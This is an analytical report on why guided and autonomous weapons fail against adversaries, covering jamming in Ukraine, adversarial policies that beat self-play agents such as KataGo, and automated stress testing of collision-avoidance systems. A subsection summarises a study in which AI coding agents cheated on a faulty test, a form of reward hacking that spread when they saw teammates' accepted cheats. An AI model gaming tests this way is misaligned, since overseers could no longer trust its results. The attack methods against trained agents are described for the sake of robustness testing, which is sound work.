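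If the errors follow a bell curve in each direction, the chance that a bomb without GPS misses by more than *R* metres is 2^(−(*R*/30)²). That is about 1 in 2,200 for 100 metres and practically zero for a kilometre, so the loss of GPS alone cannot explain the bombs that missed by a kilometre. They may have followed false signals, or their Soviet-designed aircraft may have given them a wrong starting position, since Russia was also jamming the aircraft's navigation.

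Improved JDAMs arrived in May 2023, about three months after the first ones. Russia increased its countermeasures, and the hit rate reached a low in July, although it was above 60 per cent for much of the year. This account draws on Ukrainian documents, and RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked American documents that suggest the same problem.

The ground-launched small diameter bomb is an air-dropped bomb, the GBU-39, adapted for launch by rocket. Ukrainian officials called the ground-launched version ineffective but gave no hit rate. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that an adapted weapon, which he did not name, had failed "for multiple reasons", including jamming, tactics and logistics. Other experts said he meant this bomb. The GBU-39 struck nearly 90 per cent of its targets when dropped from aircraft, according to the Ukrainian assessments, so jamming of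 satellite signals probably does not fully explain the ground version's failure.

### Ghost, Altius and V-BAT

In 2022, the American company Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghosts, small helicopter drones used for reconnaissance. DroneXL, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that the drones frustrated Ukrainian soldiers, and that four sources thought Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and Russian jamming would affect the aircraft.

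Anduril accepts part of this. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky quotes the company as saying that both drones struggled early on, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent. That range is the company's own figure and isn't specific to Anduril's drones. The company also says that its redesigned Ghost X later met new standards in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests, but Reuters' reporting suggests that some problems continued after the Ghost X arrived in December 2023.

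Unlike weapons that tested well and then failed in combat, the Altius has also failed in tests. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports two crashes in one month of 2025, including one in which the drone dived 8,000 feet. Anduril calls such failures isolated and a normal part of development. Britain's defence ministry says the Ukrainian Navy is satisfied with the drone, while Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment. No hit rate from tests or combat is public, so outsiders cannot tell how much jamming reduced the drone's performance.

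The V-BAT, a surveillance drone from another American company, Shield AI, is a more encouraging case. The first ones sent to Ukraine could not withstand jamming of their radio links and GPS. *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025) reports that engineers spent about eight months adding Hivemind, software that lets the drone navigate and carry out a mission without remote control. In summer 2024 the new version flew for two days against seven jammers. It then flew a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace and found a Russian air-defence system, which Ukrainian forces hit with a rocket. Ukrainian documents seen by Fortune record both tests as successes.

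The second test was unusually realistic because it faced real Russian opposition. The later evidence is more limited. Shield AI sent 16 drones and says they flew more than 35 missions in 2025 and identified more than 200 targets. That is an average of only about two missions per drone, and the figures do not include losses.

Russia also countered with physical attacks, which no jamming test covers. In April 2025, two Shahed drones destroyed a hangar in Kyiv where 30 Shield AI employees had been working two weeks earlier. The company had moved them after hearing that Russia knew about a new capability on the battlefield.

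### Known, weakly tested or unforeseen

The remedy for each failure depends on what testers knew. If they knew about a countermeasure and left it out of the test, they can add it. If they tested against too weak a version, they need better equipment or harsher rules. If they didn't foresee the countermeasure, they need more imagination or a weapon that can tolerate surprises. The table gives a judgement for the cases with enough evidence.

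| Weapon | What defeated it | What testers knew | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Fighters turning hard at low altitude | Known, left out | No good wartime fix |
| Patriot | Missiles breaking up in flight | Unforeseen | Several software changes, effect unknown |
| Excalibur | Satellite jamming | Known, probably tested too weakly | None before deliveries stopped |
| JDAM | Satellite jamming | Known, tested too weakly | About three months, then a new decline |
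| Ghost | Jamming and terrain | Known, probably tested too weakly | Over a year, result disputed |
| Early V-BAT | Jamming of GPS and radio | Known, apparently left out | About eight months |

The Sparrow missile is the clearest case. Pilots had turned to escape attackers since the First World War, so it was predictable, even without intelligence about North Vietnam, that a MiG would do the same. Ault's team found that the production tests did not adequately simulate the "real world".

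Russian jamming was also known in advance. The Center for Public Integrity reports that observers saw Russian jamming vehicles in eastern Ukraine in 2018 and that American drones had encountered such jammers there and in Syria. RUSI's *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023) quotes Edward Stringer, a retired British air marshal, as describing the pre-war assessment of Russia's electronic warfare as pessimistic. A senior American official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon had expected jamming to defeat some guided weapons. Public sources do not show exactly how testers jammed Excalibur or the Ghost, so the claim that they jammed them too weakly is an inference from the results and from the shortage of jammers on American ranges.

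Patriot is the only unforeseen case in the table, and even there someone might have foreseen the problem, because Iraq had fired modified Scuds at Iran in 1988. But this kind of judgement is too easy in hindsight. Analysts write down far more possible countermeasures than anyone can test, so after a failure someone can usually find a memo that mentioned the right one. A fairer criticism of the testers is that they gave low priority to countermeasures that were easy for the enemy and likely from the start, such as hard turns and satellite jamming.

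### Why failures are easier to find

These cases cannot show how often tested weapons fail in war. Ault investigated the Sparrow because it was disappointing, and Ukrainian officials discussed their assessments because they wanted manufacturers to fix the weapons. GAO's overview of the 1991 war found that American weapons in general had performed very well, but much of the argument was about Patriot.

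Suppose 10 of every 100 weapons fail badly in combat and the other 90 work. If every failure leads to a public report but only one success in ten does, readers will find 10 reports of failure and 9 of success, so more than half the published cases will be failures.

Other pressures have the opposite effect and make weapons look better than they are. Armies hide weaknesses from the enemy, and companies advertise their successes. The first success rates published for Patriot were far too high, and those of a less controversial weapon might never have been rechecked. The best protection against both biases is to record every firing, including those whose results nobody saw, and to choose the measure of success before the war starts.

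### From guided weapons to autonomous ones

The distinction between guided and autonomous weapons is not sharp. CSBA points out in a study of guided weapons that a Sidewinder missile is entirely autonomous once it leaves the aircraft, though within tight constraints. The Harpy, which chooses which radar to attack, has much looser constraints.

Excalibur's hit rates do not carry over to autonomous drones. Excalibur depended heavily on satellite signals, so a jammer could ruin its accuracy by attacking that one input. An autonomous drone may have cameras, maps and radar to fall back on, and the V-BAT shows that this can help. But the enemy can also try to deceive each extra sensor.

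The consequences of failure differ too. A jammed shell lands in the wrong place, and its momentum limits how far away that place can be. A drone that mistakes a bus for an army truck may follow the bus and hit it accurately. None of the jamming cases involved this kind of error, so they offer little evidence about how often it would happen. Nor did any of them involve two autonomous weapons reacting to each other. (Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, which a later section discusses, come closer to showing how an automated system can choose the wrong target.)

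The JDAM's assumptions, a good starting position and no more than 100 seconds of flight, were written down, so testers could check whether they would hold over Ukraine. When a weapon has learned its behaviour from examples, the enemy may break an assumption that no engineer wrote down.

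## How do trained systems behave against opponents they never met in training?

According to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), developers train combat drones in simulators because flight data are scarce, costly and often classified. The simulated drones need opponents, and one popular solution is self-play, in which an agent learns by fighting copies of itself.

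*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory trained a simulated fighter pilot through self-play. The newest version of the agent fought older versions, facing the skilled ones more often than the weak ones. Once the newest version won often enough, the software added a copy to the pool of opponents and training continued.

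Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, has produced programs that beat the best human Go players. It works well because the agent always has an opponent of about its own strength. It also tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, since a copy will soon exploit them and win. A weakness that no copy finds will remain, and people may not notice it because the agent beats the opponents it normally faces.

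### Exploitability

The exploitability of a fixed policy is how much an opponent gains by playing the best possible reply to it, compared with the result under perfect play. If *h*(A, B, *e*) is policy A's average score and *v* is the average score that perfect play would guarantee, then

exploitability of A = *v* − min over all B of *h*(A, B, *e*)

Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so that *v* is 0. Suppose a program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Its opponents would average:

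| Opponent | Average score against the program |
|---|---|
| A copy of the program | 0 |
| Always rock | ¼ − ¼ = 0 |
| Always scissors | ¼ − ½ = −¼ |
| Always paper | ½ − ¼ = +¼ |

The program's exploitability is therefore ¼ point per game, or about 25 points in 100 games. Testers who tried it only against a copy of itself, a rock player and a scissors player would have found no weakness.

The opponent that exposes the weakness is a terrible player. Someone who always plays scissors beats the paper player every time but loses to the program on average. Strength in this game is not transitive, so A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

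Self-play can cycle for the same reason. If each version learns only to beat the last one, the agent will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Every version beats its predecessor, but each has an exploitability of 1. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this tendency to overfit to one opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. The usual remedy is to keep old versions in the pool of training opponents, as the Johns Hopkins laboratory did.

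In theory, idealised forms of self-play eventually reach a policy that nobody can exploit, which here means playing each move a third of the time. In a complicated game, practical training may never reach such a policy. Researchers also can't check every opponent B in such a game, so they train an attacker against the finished policy and measure how much it gains. That gain is a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is, since a better attacker might still succeed where this one fails.

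### The robot that lost to a heap on the floor

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time. A blocker that they trained specifically against this runner won 86 per cent of the time, although it never stood up and just lay on the ground in contorted positions.

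The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner beat the strange blocker 99 per cent of the time, though it did much worse against the normal one. The strange blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw, with little need for physical contact.

A blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp were both unfamiliar to the runner, but each won less than 1 per cent of the time. Testers who used only those two would have concluded that the runner coped well with unfamiliar opponents.

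The attacker could observe the runner's actions without limit but could not see inside the runner's network. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of what the runner had needed. Further training against this attacker protected the runner from it, but repeating the method produced a new attacker that won by physically blocking the runner.

### Beating KataGo

The robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from poor play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They could feed any position into its neural network and read the output but had no access to the network's internal settings.

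The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Once KataGo followed a simple rule about when to pass, the attacker lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With 10 million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet amateurs could beat the attacker, so its wins against KataGo did not reflect general skill at Go.

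KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring of stones. An operator relying on that estimate would have had no useful warning.

Training the second attacker took 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. That is about three weeks on 100 of the graphics processors the team used, which a government could easily afford. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, then learned the attacker's method from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

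### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the program. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, added positions from the ring attack to its training. The second used nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning from each other. The third was a Go program built around a different type of neural network. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

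| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The program that had been through nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to the attacks it had practised against. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, which people find easy to handle once someone has explained it. The attacker that won 91 per cent of its games used a different trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones.

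The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps won 4 per cent at 4,096. But training it took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program, and even the attacker that still won 42 per cent of games at the highest setting took only 26 per cent. These results cover KataGo up to May 2024, and later versions may be more robust.

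### Attacks since 2025

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another kind of attack, made through a supposedly neutral participant, including in the video game StarCraft II. Simply retraining the targeted system against the attack did not protect it well. Such attacks matter for a weapon that has to operate among civilian ships or aircraft, because testers may vary only the enemy's behaviour and not that of bystanders.

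An adversary can also take away a victim's options. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested an attacker that blocked selected moves in small poker games and other tasks. Choosing which moves to block gave the attacker 2.2 times the advantage of blocking them at random in the smallest of one family of poker games, and 4.8 times in the largest. The victims did not recover with further training. A military test that interrupts a drone's data link at random may understate the damage from an enemy who jams the link at the worst moment.

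A new defence may become a target too. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents repeatedly rewrote the attack and defence software for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. By the fifth and sixth generations of the humanoid trial, the attackers were targeting the new defence. The study included only one run for each machine, so this may not be a general pattern, but one would expect a competent enemy to do the same.

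### Training against a population

If copies of an agent share its blind spots, an obvious remedy is to train it against many different opponents, which engineers call population training. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tried this in two simple games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*.

In one of them, a game of laser tag on a grid, they trained an agent against up to 80 opponents. When they used all 80, a new attacker needed almost twice as much training to start winning as it did against an agent from ordinary self-play. But the attacker still started winning, and training the defending agent took about 81 times as much computing. In the other game, two opponents gave the full benefit and adding more made no clear difference, probably because the game allowed only a few broad strategies.

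The 80 opponents were also less varied than their number suggests, because they had the same design and goal and differed only in their random starting points. They may well have overlooked the same moves, as red teams from the same staff college might.

Later studies similarly suggest that population training seems to help most against unfamiliar opponents who resemble the training population. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that population methods made agents in a fighting game harder to exploit, but people could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and timing low kicks well. *PoolFlip* (2025) tested a network defense program against attackers with new timing patterns and found that it coped best when the new timing was a multiple of the one it had trained on.

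Testers can also be misled if they rank trained agents by playing them against one another. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several training recipes for a card game. Late in training, the agents from one recipe played nearly 60 per cent of their games against a varied set of fixed opponents and the rest against versions of themselves. They did better than the agents from any other recipe against all four outside opponents: a random player, a hand-written program and two language models. But they finished near the bottom in a playoff among the 20 trained agents. A military that picked its drone software by making the candidates fight one another could reject the version best able to handle an enemy.

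### Air combat from AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams wrote programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one dogfights. The Johns Hopkins laboratory supplied practice opponents, from a program that flew straight and level at a fixed speed to the agent the laboratory had trained by self-play. Janes' *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* reports that the teams faced five of the laboratory's programs in the first round of the final event. The teams then fought one another.

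Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 in the final. Its agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, in all five fights. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had some unrealistic advantages, such as perfect information about both aircraft.

By the standards of such tests, the opponents were varied, since eight organisations had built agents in different ways. But every agent flew the same aircraft in the same simulator, with no hidden information and no jamming. Banger mostly used standard F-16 tactics. He lasted longest in the fifth fight, when he tried aggressive manoeuvres out of the plane of the fight. He may have been starting to find a weakness, but one fight is very little evidence for that. Wang's team found the weakness in KataGo by training an attacker against a finished copy of it, but DeMay and colleagues describe no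 event in which anyone did this with Heron's agent.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. It made 21 test flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Edwards Air Force Base, which hosted the flights, says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in the process. DARPA's *ACE* describes the mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 as the first of their kind. They showed that agents trained in simulation could fly a real fighter close to another aircraft, but provided much less evidence about how the agents would behave against unfamiliar enemies.

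An Air Force test pilot made the same criticism in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which lists real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A still lacked.

The Air Force has since begun to fill the first of these gaps. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that AI agents used data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts over eight flights. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, identifies the target as a T-38, an American training jet. Intercepting an aircraft with a real sensor is harder than doing so with perfect information, but it is still very different from fighting a pilot who is trying to deceive that sensor.

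AI has made fast progress in flying combat aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI mock dogfights within visual range as routine and combat at longer distances as the next step. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in war. At longer distances the aircraft will depend more on radar and data links, so an enemy's secret radar modes and jamming will matter more than in a dogfight.

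### Teammates as a source of surprise

A drone may also behave differently among its own teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

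In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. How the agents learned about acceptance also mattered. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do so.

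All the tasks involved programming, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the 94 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often armed drones would break their rules. The study also concerns teammates, whereas an enemy wants the weapon to fail. Testers can still learn from it that good behaviour in solo trials may not carry over to a group. If drones share a record of which attacks counted as successes, for example, testers should add a successful attack that broke the rules and see whether the drones copy it.

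### How far the results carry over to weapons

An enemy in a war would have a harder time than the researchers who attacked KataGo. The researchers could play as many games as they liked against a program that never changed, and they saw the result of every one. An air-defence crew may meet a particular drone only a few times, see it poorly, and never learn why it missed. The drone's view of the crew also varies with rain, distance and light, so a trick that depends on an exact pose, like the blocker's on the floor, might fail. A broader trick might still work, since a person could learn the ring attack and use it against programs that the attacking program had never trained on.

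A captured drone would remove much of this protection. With a working copy of its software, the enemy could practise against it in a simulator, with at least as much access as Wang's team had. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults. Freezing the model is sensible for a test programme, but it also lets the enemy practise against a model that does not change.

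In other ways, a Go program should be easier to defend than a weapon. The rules of Go never change, each player has a limited set of moves, and KataGo was far better than any human. A weapon's real opponent can do things that the simulator's designers left out. Gleave and colleagues also found that their attacks worked better on humanoid robots than on simpler four-legged ones, whose policies had fewer inputs. A drone with a camera has far more inputs than either robot.

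The experiments show that a policy can beat every opponent in a large and varied field and still lose almost every time to one trained against it. Testers therefore cannot infer from a drone's record against its usual opponents how badly it could do against a specialised enemy. The experiments do not give a failure rate for weapons.

Testers can at least measure how hard that specialised enemy would be to create. They could give a separate team a copy of the finished weapon's software and record how much computing and practice the team needs to beat it reliably. The next section covers automated ways of running this test. If the team succeeds in three weeks, commanders should assume that a capable enemy could do the same soon after capturing a working drone.

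## Can automated search find the failures before an enemy does?

An automated search for weaknesses produced the attackers that beat KataGo. Engineers use a similar method, called falsification, to test aircraft, cars and ships. A program keeps changing the conditions in a simulator until the system breaks a safety requirement, such as "never pass within 10 metres of another aircraft". The simplest programs measure how close each run came to a failure and adjust the conditions to get closer.

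Full simulations are slow, so some testers train a fast model to predict which ones are worth running. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes a tool that predicts how near a drone will pass to obstacles, so testers can pick out the dangerous cases first. The tool ranked first against the entrants in the 2024 and 2025 UAV Testing Competitions, and second against those of 2026.

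Automated search can easily find failures that teach engineers little. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into one's lane at the last moment, causing a crash that no driver could avoid. Engineers would rather know which failures are likely.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. A simulator runs the system and its surroundings one step at a time. At each step *t*, a search agent chooses a disturbance *x*ₜ, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another pilot's turn. A likelihood model gives the probability *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) of that disturbance when the simulation is in state *s*ₜ. The agent's task is to

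maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure.

The search looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. The agent learns from a reward with two parts. At every step it receives log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances. At the end it receives a fixed reward if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it did not. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. The miss-distance penalty lets the agent improve before it has found any failure.

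Suppose two drones approach each other head-on. The drone under test takes a reading of the other's position once a second and has time for four readings before they meet. Each reading has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and showing the other drone safely off to one side. To avoid false alarms, the drone dodges only after two correct readings in a row. It then moves sideways at 20 metres a second. With C for a correct reading, W for a wrong one and a fixed reward of zero for a collision, some of the possible runs are:

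| Readings | Probability | Miss distance | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCCC | 0.6561 | 60 m | −60.4 |
| WCCC | 0.0729 | 40 m | −42.6 |
| CWCC | 0.0729 | 20 m | −22.6 |
| CWCW | 0.0081 | 0 (collision) | −4.8 |
| WWWW | 0.0001 | 0 (collision) | −9.2 |

An agent that starts with all readings correct can increase its reward by making one of them wrong, and increase it again by moving the error to the second reading. It then finds that two well-timed errors cause a collision. Four errors also cause a collision, but they earn a lower reward because they are 81 times less likely than two.

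A computer can check all 16 sequences in this example, but ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps would give 10⁵⁰ sequences, too many to check. Lee and colleagues therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, which treats each choice of disturbance as a branch. Each run follows the branches with the highest scores so far, adds a new branch and picks the remaining disturbances at random. The result updates the score of every branch the run followed. Rarely tried branches get a bonus so that the search doesn't settle too early. Other researchers use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that picks the disturbances.

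Testers can use this method without the system's code. In the version for closed software, the agent controls only the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator, and it returns to an earlier moment by replaying them. A military could use the method on a weapon whose supplier keeps the code secret, or on captured software that examiners can run but not read.

### Near-collisions in ACAS X

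Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace the older system, TCAS, and gave prototypes to Lee's team. Each simulated encounter began with two aircraft in positions taken from a statistical model of traffic, built from radar records of the whole US airspace. The sensors made no errors, and the pilots obeyed every instruction, normally five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search agent could change only how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. It earned the reward for failure if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

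The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters, while random sampling found none in the same computing time. The search was designed to make ACAS X fail, so 18 per cent is not the system's failure rate. In about six million random encounters from the same traffic model, a later version had roughly 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS.

Several failures depended on timing. In one, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in height before the pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In other cases, an aircraft was turning or descending unusually fast, or a pilot briefly did the opposite of the instruction before obeying it.

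With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some happened because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, normally so that one climbs when the other descends. In these cases, each aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. This is a good example of interaction risk, because rules that work for any two aircraft failed for three. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

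Lee's team also searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and found 28. They found 39 in the reverse search. The 28 came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22, so both counts include several variations on the same encounter. A military could run this comparison after each software update to find encounters in which the new version fails and the old one did not.

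### One failure, many failures or a probability

Eight of the 16 sequences in the drone example end in a collision, with a combined probability of 2.8 per cent. Engineers can start a repair once they know one of the eight, but they need a varied set to avoid leaving other weaknesses unfixed, and they need the total probability to decide whether the risk is acceptable. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that MIT Press scheduled for November 2026, covers both before turning to formal methods.

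Adaptive stress testing is good at finding a failure but less good at finding a variety of them. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it on the software of a commercial self-driving truck. They added errors to the truck's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position during a lane change. The truck never crashed in 2,000 random runs. After training, the stress-testing agent caused a collision in about 95 per cent of 300 runs, but it tended to repeat a single pattern.

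Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30 per cent of its runs, uses the model to generate new runs and repeats the process. Only nine of its 300 final runs ended in a collision, but these were more varied and required sensor errors that were much more likely to occur. Finding each collision cost about 52 cents in computing, compared with 2 cents for stress testing, so a weapons programme could easily afford to use both.

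### Importance sampling

Testers could estimate a failure probability by running random simulations and counting the failures, but rare failures require many runs. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10 per cent takes 10ʳ⁺² runs, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure.

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because testers deliberately make failures common and then correct for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a sequence *x* in normal conditions and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. After *N* runs, the estimate is

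P(failure) ≈ (1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all the runs that failed.

In the drone example, testers might raise the chance of a wrong reading from 10 to 50 per cent. Each of the 16 sequences then has a probability of 1/16, and half the runs end in a collision. A collision after two wrong readings counts as 0.0081 ÷ 0.0625, or about 0.13. One after three wrong readings counts as about 0.014, and one after four as 0.0016. The resulting estimate averages 0.028, the true probability of a collision. Reaching a typical error of 10 per cent takes about 310 runs instead of 3,500.

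*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the method can go badly wrong if the test leaves out some of the more likely failures. Suppose the testers believe that only errors at long range matter, so they make the first reading wrong in every run. They will still see plenty of collisions, but none that starts with a correct reading. Their estimate will settle at 1.1 per cent instead of 2.8, and more runs will only make them more confident in it.

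Automated search gets harder as the number of conditions grows. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of self-driving car tests, reports that practitioners already use related methods for rare events but consider scenarios with many variables a major limitation.

### An enemy who chooses the unlikely

These calculations depend on the likelihood model *p*. For ACAS X, this model was based on ordinary air traffic, which made sense for a system that protects airliners from accidents. In some of the near-collisions, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. Lee and colleagues judged this extremely unlikely, and noted that making ACAS X intervene earlier would cause more alerts. An enemy pilot might choose the same manoeuvre because it works. Weapon testers should therefore keep the failures with the lowest likelihood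 under the model and assess how hard each would be for an enemy to cause.

Testers can also build that question into the search with little change to the algorithm. They replace log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) with −*c*(*x*ₜ), where *c* measures the burden an action places on the enemy in money, transmitter power, lost aircraft or risk of discovery. They also remove any action that is beyond the enemy's ability. The search then looks for the failure the enemy can cause with the least burden, instead of the most likely failure.

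In the drone example, this could reverse the ranking. Four wrong readings in a row have a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening by accident if the errors are independent, but a jammer that spoils every reading while it is on causes all four without its operator having to time anything. Producing exactly two errors at the right moments would be harder for the enemy, although this is much more likely to happen by chance.

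Because a cost is not a probability, importance sampling no longer gives a failure rate unless someone estimates how often the enemy will choose each action. Testers instead learn the lowest known cost of making the weapon fail, and the enemy may find a way that costs less. Analysts also have to estimate *c*, which brings back the uncertainty of the threat model.

Several studies have used opponents that act deliberately. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to steer other ships into one that was trying to avoid them. The reward favoured interception and discouraged abrupt changes of course. The agent caused a collision in 68 of 100 scenarios. In some of the others, its ships were too slow or too far away to reach their target. Those scenarios are reassuring because a cleverer opponent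 with the same ships could not have reached the target either.

The researchers then made the target ship turn left instead of right to avoid a collision, and the agent's success rate fell to 19 in 100. After more training against both versions, it rose to 55 in 100. A tester who only repeated the old attacks on the updated ship would have concluded that the update had removed most of the danger. The agent's original training had taken about six days on 64 processor cores, and the retraining used the same number of steps, so the update might not protect the ship for long against a determined enemy.

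An enemy can also interfere with what a system senses. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) simulated an attacker against standardised ACAS X code and found that the attacker could trigger an alert in 44 per cent of cases. Lee's team could not have found this weakness, because their simulated sensors were always right. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) weighed damage to a simulated drone's mission against the chance of detection, and found attacks that cut mission success from about 98 per cent to under 30 per cent.

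*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that validating a model only under normal conditions provides "no evidence" of how it behaves against an active adversary. This is slightly too strong, because an enemy can exploit failures that such testing reveals. For example, if a drone crashes in ordinary fog, the enemy can wait for fog.

### When the search finds nothing

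In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, Lee's team could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. The search kept finding more failures with more computing time. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification programs on a set of AI-controlled systems, and each program failed to break at least one system that another broke. In the ship study, an agent that made sharper turns caused a collision after two others had failed to. Testers should therefore run several different kinds of search, and even then finding no failure does not prove that a weapon is safe.

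Testers can start searching for failures before the enemy has a copy of the weapon. But a search, like any programmed opponent, can only use the jammers, decoys and reserve modes that someone has put into the simulator. Automated search is therefore most likely to find failures before the enemy does when they require only familiar means, such as a hard turn or ordinary jamming. Such means caused many of the weapon failures in Vietnam and Ukraine.

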